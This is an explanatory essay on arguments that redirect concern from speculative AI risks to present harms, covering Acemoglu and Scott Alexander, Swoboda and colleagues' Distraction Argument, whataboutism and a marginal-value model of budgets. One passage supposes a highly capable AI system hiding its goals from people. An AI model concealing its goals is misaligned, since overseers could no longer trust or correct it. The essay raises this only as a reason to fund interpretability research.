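# "Instead of Worrying About X, Worry About Y": When Redirecting Concern from Speculative to Present Harms Is Justified

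## The argument and its parts

A redirection argument is a call to worry less about one danger and more about another, in the form "instead of worrying about X, worry about Y". X is usually distant or uncertain, and Y is usually a harm already under way. Commentators have used the argument about nanotechnology, human enhancement and artificial intelligence, but it need not concern technology. Someone could also argue that people should worry about road deaths instead of an asteroid strike, or about this winter's flu instead of the next pandemic.

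Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who later won a Nobel prize, made this argument in The Washington Post in July 2021. *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, a rebuttal by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, quotes the article's main passages and objects chiefly that danger now is no evidence against danger later. Acemoglu listed well-known people, among them Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who had warned that a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) might run amok. He wrote that readers should be afraid "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". He argued that existing systems did narrow tasks and came nowhere near true reasoning, but that their effects could still be pernicious. He called the effect on jobs the most ominous, saying that firms that raised their use of AI by 1 percent cut their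 hiring by about 1 percent. He also pointed to surveillance, including that of the Uyghurs in China. A short MIT News notice of the article also mentions effects on criminal justice and democratic debate, and his call for oversight of how people apply AI. He ended by urging readers to recognise the harm AI was already causing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

The argument has five parts. X is superintelligence. Y is a set of present harms: lost jobs, surveillance, and damage to courts and politics. The audience is the readership of a national newspaper, people who vote and argue but mostly don't fund or do AI research. The scarce resource is worry, and the closing advice makes sense only if worrying about X uses up something that Y needs. The recommended shift is total, because Acemoglu told readers to stop worrying about X, not just to worry less. He has broadly kept to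 this advice, according to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on ‘pro-worker’ systems to avoid widening inequality*, a news agency's report on a later paper of his.

Y deserves as much scrutiny as X. A present harm is one that is already occurring and that someone can count or document, such as the surveillance of the Uyghurs. Large-scale job loss was a weaker example in 2021, because the paper behind the hiring figure, which Acemoglu co-wrote, found no discernible link between exposure to AI and employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. In *Harms of AI* (2021), a longer essay, Acemoglu acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms he described were "imminent or substantial". Part of his Y was therefore also a forecast, about harms he wanted people to understand before they became hard to reverse.

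Fourteen years earlier, the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann had made the same argument about nanotechnology and had been more explicit about what was scarce. In *If and Then* (2007), he objected to the time ethicists were spending on indefinite lifespans and on machines that join minds together. "Ethical concern is a scarce resource", he wrote, and ethicists should not squander it on incredible futures while technologies already in development went unexamined. He also explained how X comes to get so much attention, through what he called foreshortening the conditional. A writer begins with an "if" (if science could ever defeat ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounted to murder) but drops it by the end of the sentence, so that anyone who doubts the research already appears complicit in murder.

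Nordmann's X and Y differ from Acemoglu's, but the differences in audience and in the resource at stake matter more. Nordmann was addressing professionals about their working time. An ethicist who spends a month on immortality has a month less for the toxicity of nanoparticles, which Nordmann thought was one of the few problems nanotechnology had raised by then. Acemoglu was addressing newspaper readers, and it is much less obvious what they lose by worrying about superintelligence.

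### Three meanings of "speculative"

Someone who calls X speculative may mean that it probably will not happen, that it will not happen soon, or that nothing like it has happened before. Nordmann conflates these meanings. The futures he criticises are improbable and remote, and they depend on breakthroughs that looked "theoretically possible at best" when he wrote.

Ordinary life pulls the meanings apart:

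- **Improbable.** Lightning could kill a hiker this afternoon. That is very unlikely, but it would be immediate, and there are plenty of past cases from which to work out the odds.
- **Distant in time.** A thirty-year-old will probably need an income at eighty. The need is half a century off, yet it is likely, and every earlier generation has been through it.
- **Without precedent.** An office is switching to newly written payroll software on Monday. A failure would be days away and may well be likely, but this program has never run a payroll, so it has no record of failures to consult.

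Each meaning of "speculative" gives a different reason for caring less. A low probability reduces the expected loss, though a large enough harm can make up for it. Distance in time doesn't reduce the expected loss by itself, but it leaves time to act, which is a reason to wait if the remedy is quick and to start at once if it takes decades, as saving for a pension does. Without precedent, the probability is unknown and may be high. The office manager can still ask how other new payroll systems fared, but her answer will depend on which systems she thinks are comparable, and a colleague could reasonably pick others.

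Nordmann notes one of these differences himself, in a footnote about climate change. The claim that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if warming continues is also an "if" about the future. He does not object to it, because it prompted people to check in the present whether the trend would continue and whether anyone could stop it. He objects to the enthusiasts for immortality skipping that check, not only to their claims being about the distant future.

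Psychology offers a partial explanation of why people blur the meanings. Trope and Liberman's construal level theory concerns how far away things feel. *Climate Change From a Distance*, a study of attitudes to the climate, lists the theory's four dimensions of distance as when an event occurs, where, to whom, and whether it occurs at all. Precedent is not one of them. The theory thus separates "when" from "whether", but according to *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory*, the dimensions influence one another and produce a single sense of distance. If so, an event fifty years away may come to feel unlikely merely because it is far off.

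Strictly, a speculative harm is one that has not yet occurred in the form people fear, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequencies. The payroll case fits this definition, which does not specify how likely the harm is or how soon it might come. Superintelligence fits too, though Acemoglu set it aside more because it seemed distant. He argued that progress to date had little to do with general intelligence and that the systems of 2021 could not reason. Reasons of that kind can go out of date, and he has since told Fortune (2026) that only someone with their head in the sand could now call AI a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings words together without understanding.

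### What people can redirect

"Worry" is a loose word for what a redirection argument asks people to move. At least five different things go under it.

| What moves | What limits it | Where it leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling worried | Possibly an emotional limit, possibly nothing | Survey answers |
| Paying attention | Waking hours, space on a front page | News counts, social media posts |
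| Supporting a policy | Very little in a poll; a crowded timetable in a parliament | Polls, votes |
| Spending money | The budget, until someone raises it | Accounts, grant records |
| Spending working time | Hours, and the number of trained people | Staff lists, publications |

A shortage of one resource, such as news coverage or money, does not imply a shortage of another, such as public concern or support. A newspaper has only one front page, but readers may stay just as worried about a story after it is dropped from that page. A voter can tell a pollster that she favours both flood defences and vaccine research, though the finance ministry may have money for only one of them this year.

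Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) measured such a split during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, they tested the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that a new worry reduces older ones, and a matching hypothesis about attention. As worry about the virus and attention to it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Measuring only attention or only worry would therefore have given a misleading picture of how the pandemic affected concern about climate change.

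Acemoglu told readers what to worry about, but he wanted more than a change in their concerns. His essay argued that limiting AI's present harms might take regulation and policies to redirect AI research, which use up legislative time and public money. For his advice to work, readers who stop fearing superintelligence must become more concerned about jobs and surveillance, that concern must turn into support for particular measures, and legislators must then act on it. Different people control each step, so a reader can follow the advice exactly without any of the later steps taking place.

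### Crowd-out, recovery, substitutes and complements

The advice assumes that attention to X reduces attention to Y or action on Y. This causal claim, the distraction claim, can be true to any degree, and two quantities describe the degree.

The crowd-out rate is how much Y loses for each unit that X gains. If a newspaper prints ten more stories about X this month than last and, as a result, three fewer about Y, the rate is three in ten. The other seven replaced sport or celebrity news, or made the paper longer. At a rate of ten in ten, Y would lose as much as X gained, as people who make the argument often seem to assume.

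The recovery rate is the share of what people withdraw from X that reaches Y. If a foundation closes a £1 million programme on X and £200,000 of that money goes to Y, the recovery rate is one fifth. The rest might go to the foundation's museum grants or back into its endowment.

Crowd-out measures how much Y loses as X grows, and recovery measures how much Y regains as X shrinks. The two can differ. An editor who cut stories about Y to make room for X may fill the space with election coverage once X fades. Advice to stop worrying about X depends on recovery, and even proof that X took all its attention from Y would not show that Y would get any of it back. Both rates are also specific to a resource, a group of people and a period, so a rate that holds for headlines over a month may not hold for research grants over ten years.

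Two concerns are substitutes if more of one lowers the other, and complements if more of one raises the other or makes work on it more effective. A town that inspects old houses for fire hazards will also find some leaking boilers, so money for the first problem helps with the second. The same two dangers can be substitutes in one resource and complements in another. COVID-19 and climate change behaved like substitutes in attention but looked more like complements in worry. Sisco and colleagues found that worry about one was positively related to worry about the other, and the public's sense that the two hazards were connected did not fully explain this. Where two concerns are complements, persuading people to drop X does some harm to work on Y.

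### What the different kinds of evidence can settle

Some of the argument can be examined without data, including whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Whether money or time does more good on Y than on X depends on what the next pound or hour would achieve on each, and a high crowd-out rate does not show which is better. The distraction claim, however, is about how people and institutions behave, so researchers can test it by observation.

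Experiments give the clearest evidence on whether one worry weakens another in the same person, usually over a few minutes, but they can't show how a government will spend its budget. The researcher randomly assigns some people to read about X and the others to read something else, then asks everyone about Y. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, reading about X made the difference.

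Surveys and news records cover longer periods and larger shocks. When a new concern arises suddenly, as COVID-19 did, researchers can track older concerns across whole countries, but much else changes at the same time and may be the real cause of any shift. Records also differ in which resource they measure. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* used Twitter discussions from 2019 to 2021 and found a pattern consistent with the finite pool hypothesis, but the number of posts on a subject measures attention, which can fall while the people who used to post stay just as anxious.

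Records of donations, research funding and staff show whether money and working time moved. They are also the most likely to reveal a recovery rate, because when a programme closes, someone can try to trace the money it leaves.

Only the record of past redirections can show what happened after people took the advice or refused it, including whether Y benefited and whether X turned out to be as harmless as promised. This record is hard to interpret because people remember false alarms and disasters better than the cases in between. Also, a danger that never materialised may have been imaginary, or the people who worried about it may have prevented it.

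## What the argument claims and whether its conclusion follows

"Instead of worrying about an asteroid strike, worry about road deaths" can express at least four arguments. Each makes a different claim and needs different evidence, though a speaker can switch between them within a paragraph.

| Argument | What the speaker claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Refutation | Roads kill people every day, so no asteroid is going to hit us. | Evidence about asteroids |
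| Priority | The next million pounds would save more lives on the roads. | A comparison of what the money would buy |
| Distraction | Talk of asteroids makes councils neglect road safety. | Evidence that councils would do more without it |
| Motive | The people who warn about asteroids gain when roads stay dangerous. | Evidence about who gains |

Only the priority argument bears directly on what to do. A donor with £100 to give can accept it while believing that asteroids are a real danger and that concern about them has never led anyone to neglect road safety. The distraction argument doesn't by itself show what to do, because if asteroid defence does more good than road safety, it is right to move money from road safety to asteroid defence.

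People often mix the four. UW Medicine's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a university notice about an article in the Journal of Medical Ethics, says that forecasts of catastrophe draw attention away from problems AI is already causing. It also calls some of the forecasters "spotlight-seeking luminaries", which hints at a motive. Evidence that the forecasts distract people would not be evidence of that motive, or vice versa.

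### Why a present danger does not rule out a later one

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander read Acemoglu's article as an attempt to refute the view that AI might be dangerous in the future. In his summary, the article argues that AI is dangerous now, so it can't be dangerous later. He wrote that the same reasoning would mean nobody needs to worry about climate change causing mass famine by 2100, as people have warned it could, because it is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires.

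Hardly anyone would accept that. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and here the fires could be real and the famine could still come. If anything, the fires are a reason to think the famine is a little more likely, because warming contributes to both.

Pointing to Y counts against X when Y explains away the evidence for X. Suppose a man fears a heart attack because he has chest pain, and his doctor finds indigestion. The finding makes a heart attack less likely because it gives the pain another cause. Lost jobs and surveillance don't explain away the reasons for fearing superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes the usual case for that fear as starting from the difficulty of specifying exactly what people want a machine to do, and surveillance in China doesn't reduce that difficulty.

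Alexander was not entirely fair to Acemoglu. He complained that the article's only argument was that AI does bad things now, but the passage he quoted includes two sentences on how narrow AI's abilities were. Those sentences give a reason to doubt X that does not depend on Y. To refute X, Acemoglu would have had to defend them at length, and his list of present harms could not support them.

### The casserole and the house fire

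Some of Alexander's readers thought he had taken the phrase too literally. One compared it to telling a cook not to worry about overcooking the casserole, because the cooking has set the house on fire and someone needs to call the fire department. The speaker isn't denying that the casserole will probably be overcooked, only saying that the fire is more urgent.

This is a fair account of how people talk, and it turns the refutation into a priority argument. But the example is persuasive because of details that the AI case lacks. The cook is one person who can't make the call and save dinner at the same time, the call takes two minutes, and the house is worth far more than the casserole. Acemoglu was addressing many readers, who can attend to different problems, and the danger he told them to set aside would, if it came, be far larger than the harms he told them to attend to.

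Urgency also justifies only doing Y first, and "stop worrying about X" asks for more than that.

### The argument with its premises written out

A priority argument addressed to a whole society needs more premises than one addressed to a cook. In full, it runs:

1. X and Y draw on the same limited resource, such as a budget, a trained workforce or parliamentary time.
2. X takes an appreciable amount of that resource.
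3. What people withdraw from X goes to Y.
4. The next unit of the resource does more good on Y than on X.
5. Y loses nothing it needs when people drop X.

Therefore, people should move some of the resource from X to Y.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows, because each unit moves from a place where it does less good to one where it does more, and the move itself does no harm. Premises 3 and 5 are stricter than necessary. A move can still be worthwhile if some of the money doesn't reach Y or Y suffers a small loss, as long as Y's advantage is large enough to make up for it.

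**Premise 1** is that X and Y share a resource. Otherwise they don't compete, and dropping X frees nothing that Y can use. Alexander pressed this point in a follow-up, *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* He wrote six sentences on Acemoglu's pattern and found that they all sounded false. One was that people should worry about smaller conflicts, such as the civil war in Ethiopia, instead of nuclear war. Another contrasted police brutality with police faking evidence. He suspected that if two topics are closely related, concern about one helps the other, and that if they are unrelated, they compete only in the sense that vineyards and space programmes compete for land and labour.

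The dilemma does not hold in every case. Even unrelated bills compete for floor time in the US Senate. Closely related topics can compete too. Alexander recalled an article arguing that money for research into cures for disabling conditions should go to social support for disabled people instead, and a charity or agency with a fixed disability budget must choose between the two. Premise 1 depends on whether the same person or body controls the resource, and similarity of subject is a poor guide to that.

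The fact that a sentence sounds wrong doesn't prove much either. Several readers replied that they had often seen such arguments, for instance in early 2020, when commentators told people to worry about flu instead of a new virus with a few thousand cases. Alexander also gave another possible reason such arguments are rare, that campaigners have a gentleman's agreement not to attack one another's causes.

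The shared resource might also be credibility. One reader suggested that campaigners get only two or three chances in a generation to persuade the public that something out of science fiction is a real danger. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay that rejects most distraction claims, similarly concedes that when someone lists five concerns, opponents may attack the weakest and ignore the other four. On this view, raising an implausible X could harm efforts to address Y even if it used no money or time. That would give campaigners a reason not to mention X to a sceptical audience, but no reason to think X is false.

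**Premise 2 is that X takes up enough of the shared resources to matter.** Suppose a council spends £40 million a year on its roads and £2,000 on a public lecture about asteroids. Both come from the same budget, so premise 1 is true, and road safety may well be the better use of the money. But premise 2 is false, because cancelling the lecture would free only enough money to increase road spending by 0.005%.

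**Premise 3: whatever is taken from X goes to Y.** This premise sets the recovery rate at 100 percent. If the rate is zero, X shrinks and Y stays as it was. Alexander makes this objection in his follow-up about money for research on long-term AI risk, much of which came from people whose main interest was preventing human extinction. He expected that if the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker with that interest, stopped funding AI research, it would turn to nuclear war or pandemics, and he saw no reason for it to choose unemployment. He was guessing at donors' motives and cited no grant records. By contrast, money that the disability agency withdraws from research on cures will probably still be spent on disability.

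**Premise 4: the next unit of resources does more good on Y than on X.** If this is false, moving resources to Y makes things worse overall, even if all of them reach Y. Showing that Y is real or enormous doesn't establish the premise, because even an enormous problem may already have all the money it can use. The premise also covers only the next unit. Dropping X altogether is justified only if every remaining unit spent on X would also do more good on Y.

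Someone who thinks X is imaginary needs almost no further argument for premise 4. An air-safety inspector whom every interviewer asks about the Bermuda Triangle may fairly reply that it is a distraction from pilot fatigue. But her reply relies on her disbelief in the Triangle, which she will have to defend if anyone doubts her. Alexander suspected that the argument appeared so often about AI for a similar reason. In his view, commentators thought long-term risk was silly, so they saw no loss in defunding it and were surprised when the funders, who disagreed, ignored them.

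**Premise 5 is that Y loses nothing it needs.** This fails when the same work helps with both X and Y. Alexander's example was research on making AI systems' decisions understandable. It could show how a program that advises on parole reaches its recommendations, and the same methods might one day show whether a far more capable system was hiding its goals. If a funder stopped the research because the second use was speculative, people worried about parole would lose it too.

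A defender of redirection can use the same overlap to argue that work on Y will take care of X. Swoboda and colleagues discuss one such argument, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only in combination with human recklessness, ignorance or malice, and there are already good reasons to guard against those, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence. They reply that people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which human failings matter most. They also warn that if every disaster counts as a human failing, the first premise is true of all technology and gives no guidance. Their reply is convincing against the claim that X needs no work of its own, but it doesn't address the weaker claim that some work on Y also reduces X, which would be a good reason to start with that work.

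### Swoboda and colleagues' version

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the five premises the argument would need from what critics of existential risk had been arguing in the press. They drew on a 2023 editorial in Nature, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad and a news report of remarks by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, among other sources, and did not claim that any one critic held all five premises. Their preprint appeared in January 2025, and a journal version in the March 2026 issue of Ethics and Information Technology assesses the same three arguments, the first of which is the "Distraction Argument".

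The argument has two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI when they propose laws. The second is that if the discussion has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that the discussion does distract from addressing those harms.

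The preprint puts three questions to each effect, with these answers:

| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. | No evidence. ChatGPT more simply explains both the money and the fear. | Not shown. Money could support work on both. |
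| Executives dominate debate | Partly. They are prominent, but so are academics, politicians and civil society groups. | Probably not. Their power and wealth explain it better, and tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down. | It could, but companies resist regulation in many markets. |
| Companies talk about future risks | Little evidence. Google's chief executive called biased output from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. | Doubtful. Whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's staff agreements kept employees from alerting regulators to risks. | It could, if companies also played down present harms. |
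| Politicians focus on future AI | Doubtful. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud. | The evidence points the other way. The same governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk. | In principle, yes. |

Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention and resources are not always zero-sum and concern about existential risk may draw attention to other risks. They allow that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about biased systems might prioritize cleaning up the training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that would achieve nothing. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

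Their reconstruction has two advantages over the five premises. It separates effects that talk of existential risk causes from effects that merely accompany it, which critics often fail to do. It also covers ways of setting back work on Y that don't depend on a limited supply of worry or money. For example, if executives use talk of distant catastrophe to win self-regulation, present harms go unregulated even if there is enough attention for both problems.

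However, the argument is incomplete as a case for redirecting concern. It concludes only that talk of X distracts from Y. Even if that is true, nothing follows about what people should do, including whether they should worry less about superintelligence. The argument has no premise about whether effort does more good on Y, whether Y loses anything because of the talk of X, or whether Y would recover if the talk stopped.

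The first premise is also harder to defend than it should be because, as written, it is false if any one of the four effects is missing, even though a single effect would be enough to cause distraction. It also leaves the amount of distraction unspecified. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some distraction but doubt that it is significant, and without a crowd-out rate it is hard to tell how far they and the critics disagree.

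The California bills they cite show that politicians had not abandoned present harms by 2024. But the distraction claim is that politicians would have done more about those harms if they had heard less about extinction, and a list of laws that passed can't settle that. The critics had not shown it either, and they needed to supply the evidence because they were making the causal claim.

### What a motive can show

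Critics of AI companies often support the distraction claim by attributing a motive to the companies. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met to discuss the scientific findings against them and decided to call for more research instead of fighting the findings directly. AlgorithmWatch argues that AI executives have a new strategy of talking about existential risk.

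Even if the companies do gain, which is disputed, it wouldn't follow that the risk is imaginary. *Failing to Engage*, a chapter from a critical-thinking textbook, explains why with an example about stolen stationery. If a known liar merely asserts that Tracy is the thief, his dishonesty is a good reason to doubt him. But he might instead argue that only one person entered the building that night, that this person used Tracy's PIN, and that nobody else knew it. His character is then irrelevant, because anyone can check the security system and judge the reasoning.

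The same distinction applies to warnings about AI. An executive's interests matter a great deal when he tells a legislature that his company's unreleased system is dangerous and offers nothing outsiders can check, because his word is the only evidence. They matter much less when he gives an argument that others can examine, or when people with nothing to gain reach the same view independently. In the tobacco case, the executives had an obvious reason to cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease, but it was medical research that showed the link was real.

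A motive to distract is also weak evidence that anyone is distracted. An executive who hopes to make legislators forget about privacy may instead make them suspicious of everything his company does. Swoboda and colleagues think this is likely enough to make the tactic risky. And a sincere scientist with no interest in protecting any company could still draw attention away from privacy.

Readers can also apply the test to Swoboda and colleagues. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason to check whether the paper's examples are representative, but it doesn't affect whether the two premises support the conclusion.

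### When changing the subject is fair

Someone who answers a concern about X with "what about Y?" risks being accused of whataboutism. The term has roots in the Northern Ireland conflict. In 1974 a letter to the Irish Times complained of "the Whatabouts", who answered every condemnation of the Provisional IRA by asking about something its enemies had done. In *Whataboutisms*, the philosopher Bowell (2023) finds that most such replies are bad arguments but some are good.

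One of the bad forms, the fallacy of relative privation, is very close to the redirection argument. Someone commits it by dismissing a problem because a worse one exists. Bowell's example is a radio listener who responded to President Trump's plan to ban certain flavours of vape pods by asking, "What about guns?" If the listener meant that the government should leave vaping alone because guns are worse, the argument fails, since guns do not make vaping harmless and a government can deal with both. Bowell thinks this reading is uncharitable, because the listener may only have been pointing out how little Trump had done about guns.

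Someone who asserts that Y is more important, but omits the five premises' claims about shared resources and what extra effort would achieve, commits the fallacy of relative privation. Adding those claims turns the fallacy into a priority argument, which may be sound. People who worry about X can commit the fallacy just as easily, for example by dismissing complaints about biased hiring software because extinction would be worse.

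Bowell's good cases are demands for consistency. The scholar Jay Marlowe asked why New Zealand had welcomed Ukrainians when it had been much less willing to help people fleeing Afghanistan, Myanmar or Ethiopia. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the journalist Owen Jones asked why governments did not treat the climate crisis with the same urgency. About 3,000 people had died of the virus by then, while air pollution was killing seven million a year. In Bowell's reconstruction, Jones argues that if governments can act urgently against one threat, they should do at least as much against a graver one. Neither writer wanted governments to do less for Ukrainians or about the pandemic, and Jones called action against the pandemic "necessary and pressing".

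That is a useful test for redirection arguments. Someone who says "You take this distant danger seriously, so take this present harm at least as seriously" is asking for consistency, and the argument holds as long as the two are alike in the relevant respects and the present harm is at least as serious. Concluding "So stop worrying about the distant danger" requires a further argument. Bowell illustrates the gap with a boy who refuses to tidy his room because his father has not asked his brother, whose room is just as messy. The boy may be right that this is unfair, but his room still needs tidying.

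A demand for consistency can count against X when the complaint is about standards of evidence. A foundation might fund work on Y only after a randomised trial has shown that it helps, but fund work on X on the basis of a plausible story. An applicant can fairly ask why. The foundation might answer that nobody can run a trial on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. That is a reasonable defence of using a different method, but it doesn't justify accepting any story at all. If the foundation has no better answer, it should either require stronger evidence for X or accept weaker evidence for Y, and consistency alone doesn't determine which.

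Casey and Aikin (2024), in *What About Whataboutism?*, treat the question "what about Y?" as a challenge to whether a discussion has covered everything relevant. They borrow a case in which someone runs into a burning building and carries out a child, Tiny Tim, but leaves Tiny Tom, who was right beside him. If the rescuer could just as easily have carried both, "what about Tom?" is a good question, but not a criticism of saving Tim. It would become a redirection argument only if the rescuer could not carry both children.

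Casey and Aikin consider such a question legitimate when the contrast is relevant and improves the discussion. They add that not every moral judgement is a ranking of evils, and that even someone who wants a ranking has to look at each evil on its own first. A person who cuts off discussion of X because Y is worse has therefore skipped the examination of X needed to know which is worse.

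## When redirecting limited resources does more good

Suppose a health agency has to divide its budget between this winter's flu and the next pandemic, and a columnist tells its director to worry about flu (Y, the present harm) instead of the pandemic (X). To judge the advice, the director needs to know how much good the next pound would do on each problem, and how much of the money cut from pandemic work would actually go to flu.

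### What one unit gains and loses

Write vX for the good that the next unit of money does on X, vY for the good it does on Y, and r for the recovery rate, the share of what leaves X that reaches Y. Withdrawing one unit from X loses vX. Of that unit, r arrives at Y and does r × vY of good there. The gain from the move is

r·vY − vX

and the move is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means when r is larger than vX ÷ vY.

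If money does three times as much good on flu, vX is 1 and vY is 3:

| Share that reaches flu (r) | Good gained on flu | Good lost on the pandemic | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.0 | 1 | +2.0 |
| Half | 1.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| A third | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| A fifth | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 |

If the columnist is right that flu money does three times as much good, the shift helps only if more than a third of what the pandemic programme loses reaches flu. The advice can still be harmful, because the finance ministry may take back most of what the agency cuts. Scott Alexander doubted that the funders of AI safety would turn to unemployment, in effect claiming that r, the share that reaches the other cause, is close to zero in that case.

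The formula is too pessimistic because it counts money that reaches neither problem as wasted. Suppose a fifth goes to flu and the other four fifths go to museums, where each unit does half as much good as it did on the pandemic. Flu gains 0.6 and the museums gain 0.4, so the move breaks even. To decide whether to drop X, the director has to know where else the money might go, and people who make redirection arguments rarely discuss that.

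### Why "instead of" is usually too strong

The formula applies to moving one unit of resources, but "instead of" means moving all of them, and marginal values change as more units move. An agency spends its flu money first on vaccine for nursing homes and last on vaccine for healthy thirty-year-olds, where each dose does less good. Economists call this diminishing returns. A simple way to model it is to make the good done proportional to the square root of the money spent, so that four times the money does only twice the good.

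Let the budget be 1, with a share x for the pandemic and y for flu. Suppose the total benefit is √x + 2√y, so that equal spending does twice as much good on flu. At the best split, the last unit of money does the same good on both problems, since otherwise the director could do more good by moving some money from one to the other. The marginal value of pandemic money is 1/(2√x) and that of flu money is 1/√y. Setting them equal gives √y = 2√x, so y is four times x. Since the shares add up to 1, the pandemic gets 20 percent and flu gets 80.

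Now suppose returns are constant and the benefit is x + 2y. Moving a unit from the pandemic to flu loses 1 and gains 2, however many units have already moved, so the best share for the pandemic is zero.

In the third case, the two programmes also help each other. Ventilators bought for a pandemic are more useful if flu wards have trained nurses to run them, and the nurses can save more people in a bad winter if they have the ventilators. Adding √(xy) to the first benefit represents this interaction, because the term is zero if either programme gets nothing. The total is then √x + 2√(1−x) + √(x(1−x)). It peaks where its slope is zero, and multiplying the slope by 2√(x(1−x)) gives √(1−x) − 2√x + 1 − 2x = 0. At x = 0.33 the left side is about 0.01, so the pandemic's best share is about 33 percent.

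| Share for the pandemic | Diminishing returns | Constant returns | Diminishing returns with a joint benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 1.90 | 2.51 |
| 20% | 2.24 | 1.80 | 2.64 |
| 33% | 2.21 | 1.67 | 2.68 |
| 50% | 2.12 | 1.50 | 2.62 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With diminishing returns, a director who currently splits the money evenly should follow the columnist's advice only up to a point. Cutting the pandemic's share from 50 percent to 20 raises the total from 2.12 to 2.24, but cutting it to zero lowers the total to 2.00, below that of the even split. Cutting pandemic funding entirely leaves the total about a tenth below the best possible without the joint benefit, and a quarter below with it.

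Constant returns are a realistic assumption for a small donor. Her £100 will not noticeably change what the next £100 achieves, so she can sensibly give all of it to whichever cause does more good. The same advice may be wrong for a newspaper's whole readership, because their combined donations would change how much good each further pound does.

The square-root assumption also partly guarantees its own result, because the curve is infinitely steep at zero, which makes the first penny on X always worth spending. Real programmes may do no good until they are fully funded. Half a vaccine laboratory protects nobody, so if the agency can't afford a whole one, zero may be the right amount. Even under the square-root assumption, the best share for X can be tiny. If equal spending did ten times as much good on flu, the pandemic's share would fall to about 1 percent. The case against "instead of"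 therefore depends on there being some cheap and useful first steps against X, as there usually are.

A rule of thumb from the Global Priorities Project, a research group in the effective altruism movement, leads to the same conclusion without equations. When the options lie along a range, people should choose one that could turn out to be too high or too low. The group's example is catching a train. If missing it is as bad as waiting 100 minutes, and the chance of missing it is 50 percent with one minute to spare, 3 percent with six and 0.1 percent with fifteen, the best margin is six or seven minutes, which could still prove too short or too long. Someone who recommends spending nothing on X can only be wrong by spending too little. That is fine if zero is the best amount, as it is for armed robberies (the group's own exception). Otherwise, it suggests the person has gone too far.

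### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

A real director has no table of marginal values. Effective altruists, who look for the ways of helping others that do the most good with a given amount of money or time, often estimate them by multiplying three factors:

- **Scale:** the good done by solving 1 percent of the problem.
- **Tractability:** the percentage of the problem that 1 percent more resources would solve.
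- **Neglectedness:** the percentage by which an extra pound, or an extra million, increases the resources already there.

In the product the percentages cancel, leaving good done per extra pound. Invented figures show how much the last factor can matter:

| | Y | X |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 10,000 | 2,000 on average (a 1-in-500 chance each year of a disaster that kills a million) |
| Lives saved by solving 1% | 100 | 20 |
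| Share solved by 1% more money | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Current spending | £1 billion | £10 million |
| Increase from an extra £1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Lives saved by the extra £1 million | 1 | 10 |

Y kills five times as many people as X and is twice as tractable, but the next £1 million would save ten times as many lives if spent on X. If X already had £200 million, the next £1 million spent on it would save half a life, and spending it on Y would save more lives.

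Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, relies heavily on neglectedness in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) repeats the book's point that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. *The Precipice*, Soydan's (2022) review of the book in the Intergenerational Justice Review, reports that Ord calls such work an "intergenerational global public good". It lacks resources because most of the people it would benefit haven't been born, so they can't pay or vote for it.

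One weakness of the framework is that a problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to solve it. No known method would deflect an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction, so a low budget for deflecting asteroids of that size is not evidence that more money would do much good. The tractability factor should account for this, but people often score the factors by impression, and a dramatic figure for neglect is easier to find than a reliable one for tractability.

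The answer also depends on how broadly someone defines the problem. Ord says in Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* that a huge amount of work goes into climate change but only a fraction of it looks at the worst outcomes. So climate change as a whole looks crowded while extreme climate change looks neglected, and the framework has no rule for choosing which of the two to assess. A score for a whole problem is also a weak guide to any particular project within it, because a good project on a crowded problem can easily do more good than a poor one on a neglected problem.

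It is also easy to compare the wrong budgets. Soydan reports that Ord compares the billions of dollars spent on AI with the millions spent on making sure it shares human values. That shows safety spending is small next to the industry's, but an argument about priorities needs to compare safety spending with spending on Y. The framework also ignores the recovery rate and any help that work on one problem gives to another.

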